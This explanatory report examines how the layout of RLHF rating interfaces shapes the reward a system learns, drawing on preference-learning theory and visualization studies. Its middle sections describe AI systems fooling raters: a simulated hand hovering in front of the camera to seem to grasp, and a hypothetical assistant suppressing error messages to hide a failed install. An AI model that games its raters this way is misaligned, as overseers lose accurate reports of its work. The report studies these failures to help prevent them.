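# How the layout of a feedback interface shapes the reward an AI system learns

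## Human feedback, reward models and the rating screen

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Engineers use it when they cannot write a formula for good behaviour but people can recognise it. In a typical judgment, a person watches two short clips of a simulated one-legged robot side by side on a screen. The robot hops forward and wobbles in the left clip, and topples over in the right. The person presses the left arrow key to choose the left clip as better, and two new clips appear.

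Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked paid contractors to compare two clips, each one to two seconds long. The instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen". For the hopping robot, contractors were to judge movement to the right first and use the height of one particular joint to break near-ties. The left and right arrow keys chose a clip, the up arrow recorded a tie, and the down arrow meant "can't tell".

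In this report, a rater is a person whose judgments become training data, and a behaviour is anything a rater judges, such as a robot's movement, a written answer or an image. The feedback interface is the screen and controls that raters use to view behaviours and record judgments. Its layout is the placement, grouping, order and highlighting of what it shows.

### From one key press to a trained robot

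The key press first becomes a record of the left clip, the right clip, and a pair of weights for the verdict. Choosing left puts all the weight on the left clip, and a tie gives each clip half. "Can't tell" produces no record, so the data omits the comparisons that confused the rater.

The next step is to fit the reward model, a program that gives every behaviour a score, by adjusting it until its scores predict the raters' recorded choices as well as possible. The policy, the robot's rule for choosing what to do, is then trained by trial and error to raise that score. The changed policy produces new clips, raters judge some of them, and the cycle repeats.

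A reward model can learn from few human comparisons. Contractors needed three to five seconds for an average pair, and each task took 30 minutes to five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained directly on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also taught the hopping robot to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed, using about 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Raters judged less than 1% of what the systems did during training. The reward model scored the rest, so a difference that raters overlook in a few hundred clips can also go unrewarded in the behavior they never see.

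Collecting comparisons throughout training matters. In a test with computer-generated answers, researchers gathered every comparison at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the resulting system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played the same long rally over and over.

The system also has to choose which clips to show raters. The simplest way is at random. In active learning, the program instead chooses the behaviours to ask about, usually those where its predictions are least certain. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models on different random samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed raters the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than random choice. The theory has since improved. *Towards Optimality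 in Active Preference Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm with a proven limit on how many answers it needs, but leaves open how the quality of a reward model affects the language model trained against it.

Language models go through much the same loop, with written answers in place of clips. Their training usually adds a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from the starting model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). RLHF is now only one part of this training, alongside training on example answers and on problems whose answers a computer can check (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Companies also use AI judges in place of people, and outsiders do not know how much the latest models rely on each. But preference data is still used. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists it among the text used in reinforcement learning,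 and Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report that OpenAI has human trainers rating its systems' output.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Raters supply choices, but training needs scores. A preference model bridges the gap: it is an assumed formula that links a rater's hidden reward to the choices the rater makes. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two behaviours A and B with scores r(A) and r(B),

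P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

For a video clip A, r(A) is the sum of the scores of all its moments. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the probability that a rater picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores under which the recorded answers are as unsurprising as possible. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss:

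loss = − Σ [ μ(A) · log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) · log P(B preferred to A) ]

The sum runs over all recorded comparisons. The weights μ(A) and μ(B) come from the record and are 1 and 0 if the rater chose A, or one half each for a tie. With the scores above, a choice of A adds 0.31 to the loss and a choice of B adds 1.31. To reduce the loss from a choice of B, the fitting procedure moves the two scores closer together or swaps their order. A tie adds 0.81. The loss from a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, so ties also pull scores together.

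The same arithmetic gives a first idea of how a screen could get into the reward. Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 73 choose A. The best-fitting score difference is log(73/27), which is about 1.0. Now suppose another screen makes B's flaw harder to spot, and only 60 choose A. The best-fitting difference is log(60/40), about 0.4. The clips are the same and so are the raters' tastes, but the fitted gap has shrunk by more than half. (The counts here are invented.)

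Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people slip even when one clip is obviously better. This covers errors that are equally likely to favour either clip. But if a screen leads raters to favour one kind of behaviour, the fitting procedure cannot distinguish that bias from a real preference.

### The choices every interface makes

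Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, compares six feedback interfaces, from the robot clips above to recent tools for judging text. They differ in nearly everything a designer can vary. Sorted by what the rater meets on the screen, the choices are these:

- What the rater sees of each behaviour. A clip can be long or short, and a text can appear whole or as a list of its separate claims. The standard reward for the robot tasks included a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed it, because a person watching a video cannot see a torque.
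- Where each item stands. The robot clips sat side by side. Raters for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, got a list of four to nine answers to put in order.
- Which items form a group. Most interfaces show a bare pair. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead let raters compare whole sets of similar behaviours.
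- In what order items come, both on one screen and from one question to the next.
- What gets emphasis, through colour, size, opacity, connecting lines or a printed number. In the user study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, five volunteers saw each clip's total score above it, as a help with close calls.
- What the question is and which answers the controls allow. Those five volunteers could press the space bar for "equal", but the researchers asked them to avoid it. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that leaves no room for one.

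An interface choice affects the learned reward only if it changes which behaviours raters compare, which answers they give, or how the program turns those answers into training data. Some choices probably have no effect. For example, if a wider margin between two clips slows every rater by half a second but doesn't change their answers, the fitted reward stays the same.

### How much anyone has measured

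There is little direct evidence. Lambert calls the interface crucial to collecting preference data, but "more of an art than a science", because the effect of subtle interface changes on how people interact with a model is not well studied. The remark still appears in the 29 November 2026 version of his book. In the same chapter, he lists how to measure a user interface's impact in the data as an open question.

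Researchers who have worked on feedback interfaces say that the field neglects their design. Shi writes that alignment research often treats the interface as an implementation detail. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, found little or no discussion of interface design in the RLHF work on summaries that they reviewed. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, identify an underlying assumption that the interface either does not matter or is already good enough to elicit stable preferences.

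The gap also has practical causes. Researchers long lacked a common tool for such experiments, so Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) built RLHF-Blender, an interface whose rating sliders, rankings and other controls an experimenter can switch on and off. Company data is of little help to outsiders because, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has come with all of its human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

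Research on data visualization fills part of the gap. Its experimenters often hold the content fixed, change the arrangement, and record what people conclude, as a study of feedback interfaces would need to do. In *Visual Arrangements of Bar Charts Influence Comparisons in Viewer Takeaways*, Xiong, Setlur and colleagues (2021) drew bar charts in four arrangements (one set of bars above the other, side by side, interleaved, or stacked) and asked people to type what they noticed. The arrangement affected which bars people compared. A rater looking at several behaviours on a screen has a similar task, since there are more possible comparisons than anyone will make.

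Jiang, Bearfield and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Induced Groupings and How To Find Them*, explain why arrangement has this effect. Viewers first split a display into groups, then compare those groups. Earlier studies they review found that people often group items by nearness on the page rather than by colour or shape, and find it very hard to break up a group once they have seen it. In the paper's own two studies, with 20 participants each, people looked at plots of six dots and marked the ones that seemed to go together. Participants picked out dots that lined up into a trend, even when the dots were labelled as brands of fertilizer, which made it plain that their horizontal order had no meaning.

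Still, the participants in these studies were reading charts, not acting as raters. The researchers did not ask them which dots were better or train a system on their answers. The evidence therefore falls into three grades, and the weight of a finding depends on its grade.

The strongest grade of evidence is measured on the learned reward, in studies that change the interface, collect judgments, fit a reward model to them and test the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with a simple game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid. About 40 people in each of three groups compared pairs of routes. One group saw each route's total reward, another saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play, and a control group saw only the routes. The researchers then fitted reward models to random portions of each group's answers, using a preference model based on the number that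 group had seen. The models from the group shown total reward led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's did at every training set size except the largest, where the two were level. Showing the shortfall produced a similar pattern. A change to the screen can therefore change the learned reward. But the numbers came from the game's true reward, which a real project does not have, and the experiment varied the information shown about each route, not the routes' position on the screen.

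Other studies measure only human judgments, not the reward a system learns from them. Gooding and colleagues had six trained raters judge summaries of 500 documents on each of two interfaces. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.59 on the old interface and 0.46 on a new one that let them highlight words. The highlighting may not have caused the drop, because the task also changed. Raters picked the single best of five summaries on the old interface but ranked as many of the top ones as they liked on the new one. They also had six months of practice with the old interface, and agreement on the new one had risen to 0.52 over the last 100 judgments. Even if the layout alone had lowered agreement, that would not show how it affects the learned reward, since raters can agree perfectly when they all miss the same flaw.

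The weakest grade, "inferred", is for a claim that joins findings nobody has tested together. Arrangement affects which bars people compare, and a reward model learns from the comparisons people make, so arrangement should affect the reward. Both premises have support and the conclusion is plausible, but it assumes that people watching robots or reading two long answers look at a screen much as they look at bar charts. The inference also doesn't provide an estimate of the effect's size.

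## What the reward model can and cannot learn from a screen

Let x be a behaviour and g(x) be what the rater sees of it. If x is everything a robot did, including the torques in its joints, then g(x) might be a two-second video taken from one side. Using a longer clip or a second camera changes g but not x. A flat map that shows each behaviour as a dot is another g.

Let u(g(x)) be how good the behaviour looks to the rater. This apparent quality replaces the true reward in the Bradley–Terry formula.

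The program often has more information than the rater. Christiano and colleagues trained their robot reward models on the simulator's readings and the robot's actions, while the contractors saw only video. In general, the program can't use this extra information to work out what the raters missed.

### Behaviours that look alike get the same score

The derivation takes three steps.

1. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability for each pair equals the share of raters who chose that way. With enough answers, that share is the probability that the formula gives for u(g(x)) and u(g(y)).
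2. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log of the odds of a choice equals the difference between the two scores. So the fitted scores satisfy r(x) − r(y) = u(g(x)) − u(g(y)).
3. Hold y fixed as a reference point. Then r(x) = u(g(x)) + c, where c is the same for every x.

The constant c is harmless because adding it to every score doesn't change which behaviour is best. But if two behaviours look the same on the screen, so that g(x) = g(x′), then r(x) = r(x′), even with more raters or a bigger reward model.

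This result assumes a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, plenty of answers, comparisons that link all the behaviours together, and a view of each behaviour that stays the same whatever is shown beside it. Real projects can break all four assumptions.

For example, a robot's true reward might be speed + 2 × posture, where each feature is either 0 or 1. The camera is overhead, so raters can see the robot's speed but not its posture, and they judge by speed alone.

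| Behaviour | True reward | Learned score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast, good posture | 3 | 1 |
| Slow, good posture | 2 | 0 |
| Fast, bad posture | 1 | 1 |
| Slow, bad posture | 0 | 0 |

Suppose raters compare a fast robot with bad posture to a slow robot with good posture. They see a 1 for the fast robot and a 0 for the slow one, so they choose the fast robot about 73% of the time. With a full view, they would have chosen it about 27% of the time. The learned reward therefore reverses the true order of these two behaviours. It also doesn't reward good posture, so training will tend to remove good posture if it makes speed any harder to reach.

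A correlation between the two features can hide the problem. For example, if most robots with bad posture fall over, nearly all the fast robots in the clips will have good posture. Rewarding speed then also favors good posture, until the robot learns to run fast with bad posture.

A perfect correlation between features causes a different problem. Let the reward model be r = a × speed + b × posture, and suppose every clip shows either a fast robot with good posture or a slow one with bad posture. The comparisons then determine only the sum, a + b = 1. All the credit could go to speed, or all of it to posture, which no rater saw. Rewarding good posture would be a lucky accident, but if the hidden feature were a damaging torque, rewarding it would teach the robot to strain its joints. Clips that show all four combinations of the two features remove this ambiguity, and speed gets the credit.

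Raters also guess. Suppose a rater thinks that slow robots are probably being careful, and puts the chance of good posture at 90% for a slow robot and 20% for a fast one. To this rater, a slow robot looks worth 0 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and a fast one 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. The learned reward then correctly ranks slow with good posture above fast with bad posture, but it also ranks slow with bad posture (true reward 0) above fast with good posture (true reward 3). The guess moves the mistake to another pair because the learned reward still has only two scores for four behaviours.

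Christiano and colleagues tried to stop their contractors from guessing with the instruction "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." They also gave rules for some cases where the view was incomplete. If a game clip began after the player's character had died, contractors could treat it as average play. If one pendulum was visibly upright and the other was off the side of the screen, the visible one counted as better. Rules like these make raters more consistent by fixing u, the value they assign to things they can't see, but that value can still be wrong.

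### The simulated hand

The best-known case of a misleading view comes from the same project. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned instead to place its manipulator between the camera and the object. From that camera, hovering looked enough like grasping that raters rewarded it too. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier to judge depth.

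The white lines changed only g, leaving the task and the true reward the same. The case is therefore a direct example of a visual design choice affecting what a system is rewarded for. The evidence is thin, though, because OpenAI does not report how many raters the hand fooled or compare training runs with and without the lines. It says only that the lines addressed "this particular problem".

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as a failure of human perception that the model exploited. No plan is needed to explain the result, because hovering earned about the same score as grasping and was presumably easier to find by trial and error.

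### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this kind of failure into a general theory. In their model, a rater sees an observation of what the system did and forms a belief about what really happened, with a probability for each possible history. The rater then values the observation at the average true reward of those histories. This gives u a definite form:

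u(g(x)) = Σ B(x′ | g(x)) · G(x′)

Here G(x′) is the true total reward of history x′, B(x′ | g(x)) is the probability the rater gives to x′ after seeing g(x), and the sum runs over all possible histories. The guess about slow robots and posture was a simple example of this formula. Lang and colleagues call the sum the observation return and prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest average observation return, whatever its true return.

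A history's overestimation error is the amount by which its observation return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the shortfall in the other direction. From these, Lang and colleagues define two ways for a policy to go wrong, relative to the truly best policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater.
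- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error but earns less true reward. Their illustration is a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting documenting last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem concerns the case where the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The policy that RLHF selects must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple arithmetic:

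observed return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

The selected policy has a higher observed return than the truly best policy but a lower true return, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Deceptive inflation is more overestimation together with a higher observed return, and overjustification is less underestimation together with a lower true return.

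One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can run the CUDA installation normally or add a command that suppresses error messages. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further amount, say 1.

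Suppose a log reports the drivers but doesn't mention CUDA. The assistant may have stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the failure, which with that penalty of 1 is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the rater gives the hidden failure a probability p, the log's expected value is 1 − 6p. A failure that the assistant reports openly is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding it looks better to the rater whenever 1 − 6p > −4, or p < 5/6. Even a rater who is 80% sure that the assistant hid a failure will, on average, score the log at −3.8, which is higher than the score for an openly reported failure.

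More suspicious raters don't always help. Suppose CUDA will probably fail to install, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. Stopping produces the silent log, and a rater whose suspicion is above 5/6 scores it low. RLHF then favours an assistant that attempts the installation and openly reports the likely failure, which is overjustification.

In a second example, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a Python package. The default log shows nothing when NumPy installs successfully, while a detailed log shows the success but annoys the rater. If raters doubt that NumPy was installed when the log doesn't mention it, the assistant learns to produce the detailed log. If they assume too readily that it was, the assistant learns to skip installing it. Both results depend on what the default log leaves out, which is a choice about g.

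Lang and colleagues then ask whether a program that knew the rater's beliefs exactly could correct for them, and find that it sometimes could. The rater's answers determine the true return up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity, the set of changes to the reward that average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log with or without the error-suppressing command. The answers therefore determine only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values, so a reward that puts an enormous value on success with suppression fits them perfectly. In the NumPy example, the ambiguity is zero, so the program can recover the true return.

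Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A program given the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four, although they attributed one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the recovered return.

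No people took part in these tests. The theory also assumes that raters average over complete histories, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. That assumption weakens the exact thresholds more than the basic argument, which requires only that raters reward what looks good and that appearances can differ from the truth.

Later work extends the framework. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) measures evaluation error as the gap between observed and true return. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem arises whenever raters are significantly uncertain, including about what will happen next.

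### Differences that raters could see but miss

Raters can miss a flaw even when it is fully visible on the screen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) covers this case by modelling raters' beliefs about a behaviour's features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, instead of their beliefs about whole histories.

In one worked example, a rater reads four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The rater believes that none of the four blocks has a vulnerability, so the feedback carries no information about how bad vulnerabilities are. A reward that gives extra points for vulnerabilities fits the feedback just as well as the true reward. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the rater does notice solves the problem. The feedback then determines the right reward, even though the rater still misses the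 flaw in the other block.

This repair requires a model of what the rater believed about each block. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model can be enough, provided it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from large pretrained AI models, but this method is untested.

Most layout choices probably make a difference easier or harder to notice, without hiding it completely. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a formula for this:

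log odds of choosing x over y = default + attention × (true reward of x − true reward of y)

The default stands for influences unrelated to quality, such as an option's place on the screen. Attention is a non-negative number that can vary from pair to pair. When it is zero, the true difference has no effect on the choice. An even split between two answers can therefore mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better and the raters didn't notice why. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in reward.

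If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, the fitted scores are a scaled copy of the true ones, and the ranking stays the same. Uneven attention can change the ranking. For example, three behaviours A, B and C might have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because C's flaw is obvious next to B, the majority is right about every pair. But if raters see each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B, with C at 0. B scores higher than A because it beat C by a much larger margin than A did.

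This breaks the earlier assumption that a behaviour looks the same whatever is shown next to it. No single set of scores can match all three percentages, so the fitted scores can only approximate them. Xing found signs of the same problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The votes contained circular patterns, larger than chance would produce, that no single score can reproduce. Uneven attention would explain these patterns, but differences in taste between voters might too. Xing also proves that choices alone can't separate reward, attention and default, so collecting more of the same votes won't show which explanation is right.

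### Behaviours that nobody compares

A layout can also affect the reward through coverage, meaning which behaviours raters compare. If raters compare A with B and B with C, the program can add the two score differences to get the difference between A and C. The same method works for longer chains of comparisons. Xing shows that when such chains connect all the behaviours and some set of scores fits the choices exactly, that set is unique except for a constant that can be added to every score.

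Suppose raters compare walking robots with other walking robots and crawling robots with other crawling robots, but never a walk with a crawl. The scores then have two arbitrary constants, one for walks and one for crawls, instead of a single constant. Adding 100 to the score of every crawl leaves the differences among crawls unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either. The raters' answers are equally consistent with a model that scores every crawl above every walk and one that does the reverse.

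The reward model will still score both kinds of movement. The gap between those scores will come from the model's starting values, from penalties that keep its weights small, or from features the two groups share. If raters preferred faster walks and faster crawls, the model may rank a fast crawl above a slow walk. That could be a sensible guess, but no rater has confirmed it.

A single comparison between the groups connects them only weakly. If ten raters compare a walk with a crawl and split evenly, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 1 / √(10 × 0.25), or 0.63. With 100 raters it falls to 0.2. Errors also build up along a chain of comparisons, so ten links in a row, each with 100 evenly split answers, bring the standard error back to 0.63. An interface that encourages raters to compare only neighbouring, similar behaviours could therefore leave distant ones poorly ranked even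 when a chain connects them. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a test result.

Coverage can also fail over time. In the Pong test, the reward model was trained without any answers about behaviour that appeared after the start of training, and Christiano and colleagues found that it captured only part of the true reward.

A poor view can also create a coverage gap. The instructions for the pendulum task warned contractors to expect many "can't tells" when the pendulum was off the side of the screen, and those answers never entered the data. New comparisons across a gap will fill it, but if two behaviours look identical, contractors need a different view to tell them apart.

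### When the program is wrong about the options

The program can record only which options were on the screen. When there are two clips, those are the options the rater was choosing between, but with a list of nine answers or a map of a hundred dots, the rater may have considered just a few.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the problem with a shopper and a robot. A shop sells two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. The robot assumes the shopper saw both packs and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

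The formula for choosing from a set C of options shows where the error enters:

P(choose c from C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. A choice is evidence about the reward only relative to the other options in C. If the program puts the wrong options in C, it infers the wrong reward even from a sensible choice.

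Freedman and colleagues simulated this in four grid worlds, where a route could cross lava and reaching the goal was worth 2 points. A simulated person chose the best route from one set of options, and the program interpreted the choice as if it had been made from a different set. They measured regret, which is the true reward the program lost by using the wrong set. They ran 24 cases for each kind of error.

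| Options the program assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. Negative regret means the wrong assumption happened to help. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's set with the program's turns a loss into an equal gain, as long as the person would pick the same option from both. Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is then exactly zero if both orders are equally likely.

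The last row includes one case with a regret of 24.7. The worst inferences happen when the person picks the least bad of several bad options, but the program's list contains that option and otherwise only better ones. In one example, the person chose the slightly better of two poor routes. The program treated this as a deliberate choice of the longest route with the most lava, and inferred that the person wanted both length and lava.

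A more realistic bias also led to regret in a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "end". The program treated a route that avoided the lava altogether as one the person had also considered and rejected. That one mistake produced a regret of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a program should err towards assuming too many options, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. A program that counts everything on the screen already does this. If the rater noticed the best item, the second row of the table applies and the error is harmless on average. If the rater missed it, the fourth row applies, and the reward model learns that the best item lost to something worse. The last row could apply if raters also compare the items with something off the screen, such as a better answer they remember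 from an earlier question.

The numbers won't apply directly to feedback interfaces, because the simulated people demonstrated routes instead of comparing them, and the researchers mostly drew the sets of options at random. But the same mistake is easy to make with a list. If a rater reads three of five answers and picks one, a program that records the choice as four wins includes two over answers the rater didn't read. Freedman and colleagues propose that a program could check its assumed options with the person. An interface could do part of this by recording which answers the rater opened and counting only the unchosen ones among those as rejected.

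## Spacing, colour and emphasis

How raters visually group the items on a screen partly determines which behaviours they compare. This grouping starts early in visual processing and takes little effort. Psychologists describe it with the Gestalt principles, which date from the early twentieth century. People group things that are close together (proximity), look alike (similarity) or line up (continuity).

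These groups become the units people compare. In an earlier experiment that Jiang and colleagues review, people read charts with two groups of two bars. They tended to treat bars standing close together as a unit and to compare the units' average heights. After a viewer picks out one bar, nearby bars also become easier to notice, which helps explain why nearness tends to outweigh colour. People find nearness hard to ignore even when they know it is hurting their performance.

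A feedback interface might show four answers in a two-by-two grid, with the answers in each row close together and a wide gap between the rows. If raters look at answers the way people look at charts, they would compare the answers within each row first, and might never compare the top left answer directly with the bottom right one.

### Which bars people compare

Xiong and colleagues showed 74 viewers eight charts each, covering two sets of numbers in all four arrangements. One chart might show the sales of two ice cream flavours in three markets. Viewers gave two takeaways for each chart and marked the bars they meant by drawing on it, because sentences about charts are often ambiguous. For example, "East makes more revenue from Company A and B" could refer to the two companies' combined revenue or to each company separately. Two of the researchers sorted 1,100 comparisons into 12 types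 and agreed on 89.5% of them.

The most common type, at 28%, compared the two flavours in the same market. Another 17% compared one market with the other two, counting both flavours. Nobody compared mismatched pairs, such as flavour A in market 1 with flavour B in market 2.

The researchers then gave 45 visualization experts from Adobe and Tableau five of these comparisons. For each one, the experts chose the arrangement they thought would bring it out best.

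| Comparison | Arrangement in which viewers made it most | Experts' choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two flavours in the same market | No clear difference | Unclear |
| One market with the others, both flavours together | Interleaved | Stacked |
| One bar with all the other bars | Interleaved | Interleaved |
| One flavour in two markets | One set above the other | Interleaved |
| One whole flavour with the other | No clear difference | No clear favourite |

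(In the first row, the experts did have a favourite, but the paper's text and its summary table disagree on which arrangement it was.)

The experts' choices matched the viewers' behaviour in only two rows. Viewers reported whatever they noticed, while experts started from a goal, so the mismatches don't prove that the experts chose badly. But they do suggest that designers should check what people compare rather than rely on a guess.

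The comparisons in the first and last rows were among the most common, and neither depended detectably on the arrangement, so layout probably has a limited effect. If raters behave like these viewers, layout would have less effect on whether they compare whole answers than on which details they check.

Fygenson, Franconeri and Bertini (2023), in *The Arrangement of Marks Impacts Afforded Messages*, used a multiple-choice method that is easier to score. They ran four experiments with 138 to 166 US adults in each, 591 in total. Participants saw four versions of the same bar chart and a sentence about the data that was missing a word. They filled in the word, which showed they had read the sentence, and then picked the chart that made the sentence most obvious.

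In the first experiment, sorting the bars from tallest to shortest made statements about the second- and third-largest values most obvious, and the reverse order did the same for the smallest values. The order made little difference for the largest value. In the second experiment, stacked bars made totals more obvious, and side-by-side bars did the same for individual parts. Participants also preferred stacked bars for statements about one part's share of a three-part total, although earlier studies had found that people read side-by-side bars more accurately. The arrangement that makes a fact most obvious is therefore not always the one people read most accurately.

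The other two experiments concern spacing and colour. Extra gaps that split the bars into groups made statements about those groups more obvious, but made the largest and smallest bars overall less obvious. Gaps on a screen of answers might similarly help raters judge sets of answers but make it harder to find the single best one.

Fygenson and colleagues found that colour showed groups better than gaps did with two groups of three bars, but there was no clear difference with three groups of two. Colour also hid the overall extremes less than gaps did. They had expected gaps to show groups better, as most earlier research suggested. They suggest that people have trouble with more than two colours at once, but call this speculative because the number of colours changed along with the number and size of the groups. Most of the earlier research used grids of dots, so the usual ranking of spacing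 above colour may not hold on every kind of screen.

These participants could see all four charts and knew which fact to look for. A rater's task is closer to the one Xiong and colleagues set, because a rater sees one layout and has to work out what matters.

### Groups that come from the content

A designer can choose the gaps and colours, but the content also creates groups, such as the trends that people saw in Jiang and colleagues' six-dot plots. Participants who knew that the horizontal order had no meaning relied more on differences in height, which did have meaning, but there was only weak evidence that they relied less on alignment.

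The researchers used the answers to train a program that predicts which dots people will see as a group. It was almost always right on data held back for testing, but the test was easier than it sounds because the researchers had chosen the examples of non-groups partly for how badly the dots lined up, one of the things the program measures.

They then applied the program to a plot of six drink prices: two teas, two coffees and two sodas. The drinks can appear in 720 orders from left to right. For 356 of them, the program predicted that viewers would see none of the three categories as a group. Only two orders showed all three categories as groups, and each of those also produced four unwanted groups.

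A feedback interface could have the same problem. If it shows six answers in two rows, one per model, and three happen to be long bulleted lists, a rater may compare the lists with the other answers instead of comparing the rows. The risk is more direct when an interface plots behaviours as dots on a computed map, because a program then determines which behaviours appear close together.

### DxHF: splitting answers into claims

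Some feedback tools add emphasis on purpose. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface for comparing two long answers to the same question. In the usual interface, a rater has to read both texts, remember what each one said and work out which parts correspond. DxHF does some of this work in four steps:

1. A program cuts each answer into sentences, and the language model GPT-4 breaks each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each. A sentence about an actor might become "He has written two short films" and "He has directed two short films", along with others. GPT-4 is supposed to reuse the original words, but it occasionally adds or changes some.
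2. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. The interface prints relevant claims in dark text and less relevant ones in a lighter but still legible grey. The claims keep their original order unless the rater presses a button to sort them by relevance.
3. The program gives each claim an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar claims get similar numbers. It uses these to find matching claims in the two answers and draws a line between them, labelled with a keyword from GPT-4.
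4. When the rater points at a keyword, the linked claims light up, along with the matching passages in the full answers. The rater can also fold the claims away and read only the full texts.

The lines use another Gestalt cue, which is that people group connected things. They link two claims in different columns, which people would see as separate if they grouped by nearness alone.

Shi and colleagues first tried the idea on simulated raters. A language model scored 50 pairs of answers, either whole or claim by claim, and a Bradley–Terry model with an added parameter β, the rater's reliability, turned the scores into choices. Scoring by claim was more accurate, particularly when β was low. Part of this advantage may come from how the claim scores were combined. The paper describes a claim-based score as an average, but its printed formulas add the claims' scores together, while a whole answer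 gets one score between 0 and 1. Sums over many claims can differ by much more than 1, and a larger difference makes the simulated choice less random at the same β.

The main study had 160 participants, all native English speakers recruited online. Each compared five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with a plain interface. The answers came from an Anthropic dataset of human preferences, and a choice counted as correct if it matched the preference in the dataset. Accuracy was 61.6% with the plain interface and 66.3% with DxHF. The 4.7-point gain was statistically significant (p = 0.029), but the study used only ten pairs of answers, so other pairs could give a different result.

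Comparisons also took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. Some participants found the extra information distracting, and several said they would use DxHF for complex questions and the plain interface for simple ones. Shi and colleagues add that DxHF isn't suited to judging tone, style or coherence, which depend on the text as a whole.

The benefit went to less confident participants. When Shi and colleagues excluded people who gave their certainty the top rating of 5, the remaining 138 were 6.4 points more accurate with DxHF (p = 0.006). If this gain and the overall gain are both averages over people, the other 22 must have done about 6 points worse with DxHF. A group that small could show such a drop by chance, but DxHF may do little for raters who already feel sure, or may even make them less accurate.

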